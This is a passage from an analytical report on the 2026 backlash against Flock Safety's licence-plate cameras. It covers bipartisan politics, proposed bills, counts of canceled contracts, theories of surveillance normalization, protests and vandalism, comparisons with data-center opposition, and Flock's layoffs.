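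Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, dismissed Flock's August reforms as "window dressing", partly because police departments could ignore the shorter retention period. The institute (2026) also said its Norfolk lawsuit had shown that understaffed departments can't review their logs effectively. That is also a problem for Hawley's bill, which relies on routine audits by supervisors.

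### Conservatives and police who disagree

Like Lehman, the commentator Richard Hanania defends Flock from the right, arguing that its cameras "likely explain" the recent fall in crime. He relies in part on the Flock study that one of its own academic advisers later criticized. Laperruque points out that crime has fallen in places with and without the cameras.

The Daily Wire, which ran Hawley's op-ed, also published *What's Going On With Flock Cameras?* by Matt Walsh, a conservative podcaster. Walsh explains the alliance against Flock with "horseshoe theory", the idea that the far left and far right resemble each other. He argues that mass surveillance is already here, with or without Flock. That may be true, but it supports rules for every company as much as it supports leaving Flock alone.

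These writers and Hawley may disagree less than they seem to. According to Cavedon, the Manhattan Institute's defenders of the cameras accept that the technology needs reasonable regulation. Hawley accepts that the cameras catch criminals.

Some of the opposition also comes from inside law enforcement, according to *Surveillance Creep, from Nogales to Pawtucket* (Best, 2026). *Flock camera use by internal affairs unit puts DC police at odds* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the police union in Washington, D.C., learned in July that internal-affairs investigators had used Flock to track officers without their knowledge. Gregg Pemberton, the union's president, said such a powerful system needs "significant guardrails" and full transparency with the public. The department rejected the union's complaint and called the searches appropriate.

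The union asked the department to stop using Flock to track officers. The report doesn't mention a similar request for drivers, but the union's argument applies at least as well to them, since most are not under investigation for anything.

Other officers value the cameras highly. Cavedon said that a city he did not name canceled its Flock contract at a public meeting, and that two officers in the audience resigned on the spot because they wanted to keep using the technology.

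### What the three camps share

Flock's software records bumper stickers, which may explain the alliance better than any theory about political extremes. Laperruque links to logs in which officers searched for vehicles with Trump flags and stickers. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman driving to a protest in Chicago with a sticker that reads "No human being is illegal". A camera reads the sticker and alerts federal agents. The logged searches for Trump supporters' vehicles give conservatives reason to worry about the same feature.

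Cavedon thinks each side expects the government to target it at some point. Older conservatives remember federal agents aggressively enforcing gun laws in the 1990s, and progressives now see immigration agents using surveillance. He said people understand that "the boot may be on the other foot at some point". That expectation could hold the alliance together longer than anger at one company would, because control of the federal government keeps changing hands.

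The camps also agree that Flock's own policies are no substitute for law. Like Hawley, Schlott (2026) complains in *Dems and Republicans Unite Behind a Common Enemy* about the lack of national rules. Coin Center, which usually works on cryptocurrency policy, says the company seems to have drawn local police into a "quasi-national surveillance effort", and Hawley and Sanders would both agree.

### What could divide them over a bill

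A similar alliance has failed before. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The bill had supporters in both parties but stalled in the Senate, according to the ACLU of Maine.

Members would first have to choose between a ban and safeguards, and they don't divide neatly by party. Sanders and the ACLU's Chad Marlow want a ban, as do some Republicans. Fox reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, is working on a bill to prohibit Flock cameras. Cavedon expects the cameras to stay, and Hawley wants police to keep them.

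Immigration could be harder to settle. As summarized, Hawley's bill would still let local police share data with ICE, which few progressives could accept. A rule that barred sharing only with ICE would lose many Republicans. One way around this could be to restrict every federal agency, as the bills by Self and Burchett would. Republicans who worry about the FBI and Democrats who worry about ICE could both vote for such a rule. The Trump administration would probably oppose it, since the FBI is trying to buy access to the data.

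Lawsuits are another difficulty. Cato would let people sue both the companies and the police. Bipartisan talks on police reform, in which Cory Booker took part, collapsed in 2021 partly over qualified immunity, and police groups would again oppose abolishing it. A right to sue Flock and its competitors would be easier to agree on, because Hawley and Blumenthal have already proposed something similar for personal data. But that right would mostly not cover officers who misuse the system, and some libertarians, who have no reason to like Hawley's plan to license AI developers, would worry about where else he might want to use the same approach.

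Congress would also have to decide how much to leave to towns. Cavedon accepts conditions on police grants but thinks rural Kentucky and Manhattan may need different rules. The funding cutoff in the Ban Flock Act would leave local governments little room to set their own.

Cato, Reason and the Institute for Justice could all support a bill that kept the cameras but required police to get a warrant before searching past records. To vote for it, Hawley would have to accept that judges could refuse police searches, and Sanders that police would keep recording every passing car.

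## Has the public stopped accepting this kind of surveillance?

According to a database kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), two local governments ended contracts for plate readers in August 2025, and 86 did in August 2026, including Tempe and Cave Creek. Such a fast increase is surprising because some privacy scholars had expected people to get used to cameras like these.

Surveillance normalization is the process by which people come to accept monitoring as it spreads and grows familiar. Woodrow Hartzog, Evan Selinger and Johanna Gunawan explain how it might happen in *Privacy Nicks* (2024). A privacy nick is a loss of privacy too small to seem worth fighting, such as a neighbor's new doorbell camera or a watch that tracks exercise. After enough of them, people get used to being watched and stop expecting privacy. Legal protection then weakens too, because what counts as a violation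 of privacy under the law depends partly on what people expect. *Surveillance Normalization* (2023), a law journal article, warned that people who had accepted health monitoring during the pandemic could go on to accept more monitoring by police.

The public may be resigned to this kind of surveillance rather than accepting of it. In a 2023 Pew survey of 5,101 American adults, 81 percent said they were concerned about how companies use their data and 71 percent about how the government does, as Techdirt's *Why People Don’t Demand Data Privacy* notes. But 61 percent doubted that anything they did would make much difference. Communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this "digital resignation," in which people want control over their data but feel unable to get it. Resigned people may be easier to turn against the cameras than people who approve of them, because they may only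 need to see that objecting works.

### Why Flock and data centers might break the pattern

Selinger and Ramjee (2026), in *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers*, argue that normalization is not inevitable. Selinger also helped write *Privacy Nicks*, so he is explaining an apparent exception to his own theory. The explanation is salience, meaning how noticeable a harm is. The argument goes roughly like this:

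1. People accept a technology when it benefits them personally and at once, while its harms are abstract or spread over many people.
2. Once they are used to it, they judge each new technology from that baseline, and they care more about an immediate, concrete cost than about a distant benefit.
3. Each small loss they accept makes the total loss harder to notice.
4. Normalization therefore works only while the harms stay out of sight.
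5. Flock cameras and AI data centers make the harms visible in people's own towns, while the promised benefits seem small or remote.
6. People therefore resist them.

Selinger and Ramjee don't state the fourth step outright, but the argument depends on it. They also discuss a more common explanation, that people resent a tech industry that imposes AI on them without asking. They think this is true but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why people came to notice these two harms in particular.

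The fifth step is the weakest for Flock. Most of the company's cameras were already up by December 2025, yet the Institute for Justice recorded only seven cancellations in January 2026, compared with 86 in August. That rise is too large for the cameras' visibility to explain. The news coverage did change, as The Washington Post published its investigation of police misuse at the start of August.

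Selinger and Ramjee also argue that when some people resist in public, others who had assumed that everyone accepted the cameras become bolder. This fits the timing better, though the cameras' visibility probably still helped, because people who read about the misuse could go outside and find one nearby.

### Counting the towns that left

The Institute for Justice lists 284 cancellations from the start of 2025 to October 22, 2026, nearly all involving Flock. More than 60 percent came in August and September.

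| Period | Cancellations listed |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 |
| January to June 2026 | 36 |
| July 2026 | 22 |
| August 2026 | 86 |
| September 2026 | 89 |
| October 1 to 22, 2026 | 30 |

The institute campaigns against the cameras, but its method is fairly strict. It gives a date and outcome for each entry, almost always with a reason, and leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. It lists Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, twice each, so the true total is 282. About 15 entries are places that backed out before using the cameras.

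A second count, Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker*, relies on volunteers and includes suspensions. It listed more than 90 terminations for August, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. The August surge is probably real, since the two groups' counts nearly agree even though they use different rules.

Flock doesn't appear to publish its number of contracts. It does say that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, as Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, reported for NPR. That gives

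282 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.056,

or about one in 18. This is only a rough share, since a local government is not quite the same thing as an agency, and the 5,000 excludes homeowners' associations and shops.

Cancellations seem to have slowed in October. The 30 recorded in 22 days would come to about 42 in a full month, less than half of September's total, though some October decisions may not have reached the database yet. Cancellations continued in November, when San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off the city's cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

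Most entries mention residents' objections or worries about privacy, misuse or data sharing. In Oshkosh, Wisconsin, the council unanimously rescinded a contract one day after approving it. Other places left because of cost or disappointing results. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and Salida, Colorado, was disappointed with what its cameras had achieved.

Richmond, Virginia, will let its contract expire in 2027 because, the mayor said, Flock is "less useful" now that other local governments have stopped using it. Each department that stops sharing its records makes the network less useful to the others, so departments could keep leaving even if nobody else changed their mind about privacy.

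### Orders from Texas and Florida

Within about two weeks around the end of August, two states with Republican governors restricted Flock. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology. Plano then disabled its cameras, Hewitt ended its contract and Stephens County dropped plans to install any. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis's transportation department revoked the permits for plate readers along state roads, and several counties around Tallahassee ended their contracts.

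Neither order, as described in the database, outlaws the cameras. A Texas city could still pay for them itself, and a Florida town could put them on its own streets. But the orders affected places that depended on state grants or state land.

Only about 11 of the 284 entries mention either state's action, so local decisions account for nearly all of the surge in cancellations. If most had followed a governor's order, the surge would be poor evidence of a change in what residents think.

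### Maps, signs and saws

By August, DeFlock's volunteers had mapped more than 130,000 plate readers from all manufacturers, Anderson reported. The map makes the cameras more noticeable, since drivers who have seen one or two can look up how many are on their route to work.

A few times a week, Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, walked to a busy intersection and used a roof rake to hold a sign in front of a Flock camera. He had copied the idea from a man in Florida who used a pool skimmer. In September, Crystal's police announced that they would "completely end our involvement", citing residents' privacy concerns.

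NPR reviewed local news reports and found that people had vandalized Flock cameras in at least 36 states. They had sawed down poles, driven into them, shot at cameras and covered them in paint. Langley said people online were encouraging others to commit a felony without telling them it was one. He said anyone with concerns should go to their city council.

Vandalism has spread to 36 states, but that count doesn't measure public support for it, because one vandal is enough to add a state to the list. Vandalism can also end a contract without changing anyone's mind about the cameras. The sheriff in St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after thieves took half of the county's cameras. King William County, Virginia, canceled its contract after vandals damaged some of its cameras.

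Legal protest is better evidence of public opposition to the cameras than illegal protest is. DeFlock's organizers said more than 25,000 people had registered for events during a national week of action in August. That is about one American adult in 10,000, and not everyone who registers turns up. Still, Jay Stanley of the ACLU told NPR that the uprising was unlike anything he had seen in more than 20 years as a privacy advocate.

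### How similar is the fight over data centers?

Axios described Flock in August as the next big target of populist anger at technology, alongside data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Neighbors complain about the water used to cool the computers and the noise of fans and generators. Higdon's *How America Can Put Data Centers in Service of Reindustrialization* says many also fear that a data center will raise electricity prices without bringing lasting jobs.

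Both movements oppose something people can see. Weinstein (2026), in *Why data centers are such a potent symbol*, points out that data centers are very physical, while most technology infrastructure is barely visible. Local officials usually have to approve both the cameras and the data centers, so residents know which meetings to attend. In June 2026, hundreds of people went to a planning board meeting in Kenmore, New York, over a data center proposed for the site of a closed coke plant. Both movements also attract people from the left and the right.

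Nobody appears to have counted how many people belong to both movements. DeFlock The USA's *120+ Flock Cameras Pulled* (2026) covers local votes on data centers as well as camera removals, so the site is at least written for readers who are expected to care about both.

Some politicians also connect opposition to data centers with opposition to Flock. Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in late 2025. Gioino reported that when Sanders promised a bill against Flock, he wrote of stopping "Flock and AI mass surveillance". Ocasio-Cortez's complaint about poorly vetted contracts is similar to one Selinger and Ramjee hear from members of both movements, who say that nobody consulted them.

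The data-center protests support the claim that people resist harms they can see, but they are weak evidence about whether people accept being watched. A data center doesn't watch the people who live next to it, and someone can oppose one purely because of the electric bill while being relaxed about surveillance.

The Flock cancellations are better evidence than the opposition to data centers, because many towns gave up cameras they had already been using, while opponents of data centers are mostly trying to stop buildings that don't exist yet. If familiarity reliably led to acceptance, the cameras should have been harder to remove than planned data centers are to block.

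The Flock contracts were also cheap to give up. Tempe's contract was worth $80,000, according to Gioino, while a town that turns away a data center may lose far more in tax revenue. A council can therefore drop Flock to please a fairly small group of angry residents.

### Towns that stayed or switched

By the same rough calculation, about 17 in 18 of Flock's police customers had not canceled by late October. In February, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) found that several cities had debated the cameras and kept them for public safety. La Mesa, California, continued its contracts despite protests, and within weeks someone wrecked two of its cameras, according to *Across the US people are dismantling and destroying Flock surveillance cameras*.

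For most of Flock's remaining customers, it isn't clear whether anyone decided to stay. Some Flock contracts renew automatically, and Tompkins County, New York, had to vote to prevent that. A contract that is still running might mean that residents like the cameras, are resigned to them, or have never heard of them. The trackers record departures but not renewals, so it is impossible to say what share of the councils that considered whether to leave decided to stay.

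Some cities that leave Flock keep using plate readers from another company. Denver canceled its Flock contract and gave one to Axon in March 2026, according to the website breached.company. *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* (Cox, 2026) also mentions cities moving to other providers, but doesn't give a number. Residents of these cities may have objected to Flock's conduct or its national network, but they still drive past cameras that record them. The Institute for Justice leaves these cities out of its list, so its 284 entries should mostly be places that stopped using plate readers altogether.

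Several cities refused a replacement, evidently because they objected to plate readers in general. Tempe said it would not look for another company. Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon's cameras, and Albany, California, voted against Motorola's.

Even so, a town that quits Flock can't keep its residents out of every database. After Asheville, North Carolina, canceled its contract, other municipalities' cameras remained inside the city limits. The city of Newburgh has left Flock, but the neighboring town of Newburgh still uses it.

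### The layoffs

Flock cut 391 jobs on December 2, about 28 percent of its staff, ABC News reported. Voluntary departures in October had already reduced its workforce from about 1,600, according to Primack. After both rounds, it has about 1,018 employees, 36 percent fewer than before.

Flock's leaders said they laid off 28% of staff to manage costs after slower growth, according to *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026). In an email to staff, Langley and his co-founder Paige Todd called the past year "the most challenging we've faced" and said that some of the challenges were industry-wide and others specific to Flock, without saying which were which. The company did not specifically blame misuse by police or the canceled contracts.

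The backlash very likely contributed. Losing 282 customers in under two years would hurt most companies, and towns considering Flock's cameras could also see what was happening elsewhere. But Flock's sales may still have been growing, only more slowly than it expected when it hired.

Flock's plans suggest that it still sees demand for surveillance. Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* says the company will concentrate on drones, responsible plate reading and community safety, and it told staff that drones were its fastest-growing product line. Police drones can film and follow people as well as cars. If cities are replacing pole-mounted cameras with drones, residents have gained little privacy. They may also find drones harder to organize against, because a drone has no fixed location where they can protest.

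### What people still accept

Many of the people who object to plate cameras carry phones that record where they go. Cotton (2026) points out in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All* that Americans recoil from plate cameras while millions willingly tell AI chatbots private things. If people had turned against surveillance in general, they would presumably have become more careful about what they tell chatbots too.

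Drivers who use self-driving features show the same pattern. The cars have extensive monitoring systems, but the 16 users interviewed for *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) had few privacy concerns specific to the cars. They reasoned that other digital platforms already collected data about them, which is the reasoning *Privacy Nicks* predicts. The sample was small, though, and favorable to the technology, since the users had chosen to use such cars.

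National opinion on AI has become more negative, but less so than the protests might suggest. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey cited by Selinger and Ramjee, 39 percent of Americans said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025. The question was about AI as a whole, and a person could like chatbots and hate plate readers, or the reverse.

Coin Center suggests that people might tolerate phones but not Flock because they can turn off a phone's location tracking or leave it at home, while the law requires every driver to display a license plate. Stanley adds that Americans deeply dislike being watched by their government in particular. On this view, people are no less tolerant of monitoring overall than before. They accept a good deal of it from companies whose products they choose, but object when police do it to everyone.

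Doorbell cameras only partly fit this explanation. In early 2026 Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, ended its partnership with Flock after criticism of a Ring Super Bowl ad, even though the ad was for a different feature (Fortune, 2026). Homeowners choose to install these cameras, which also record neighbors and delivery drivers who had no say, and police can often get the footage. Yet doorbell cameras have met far less resistance than Flock.
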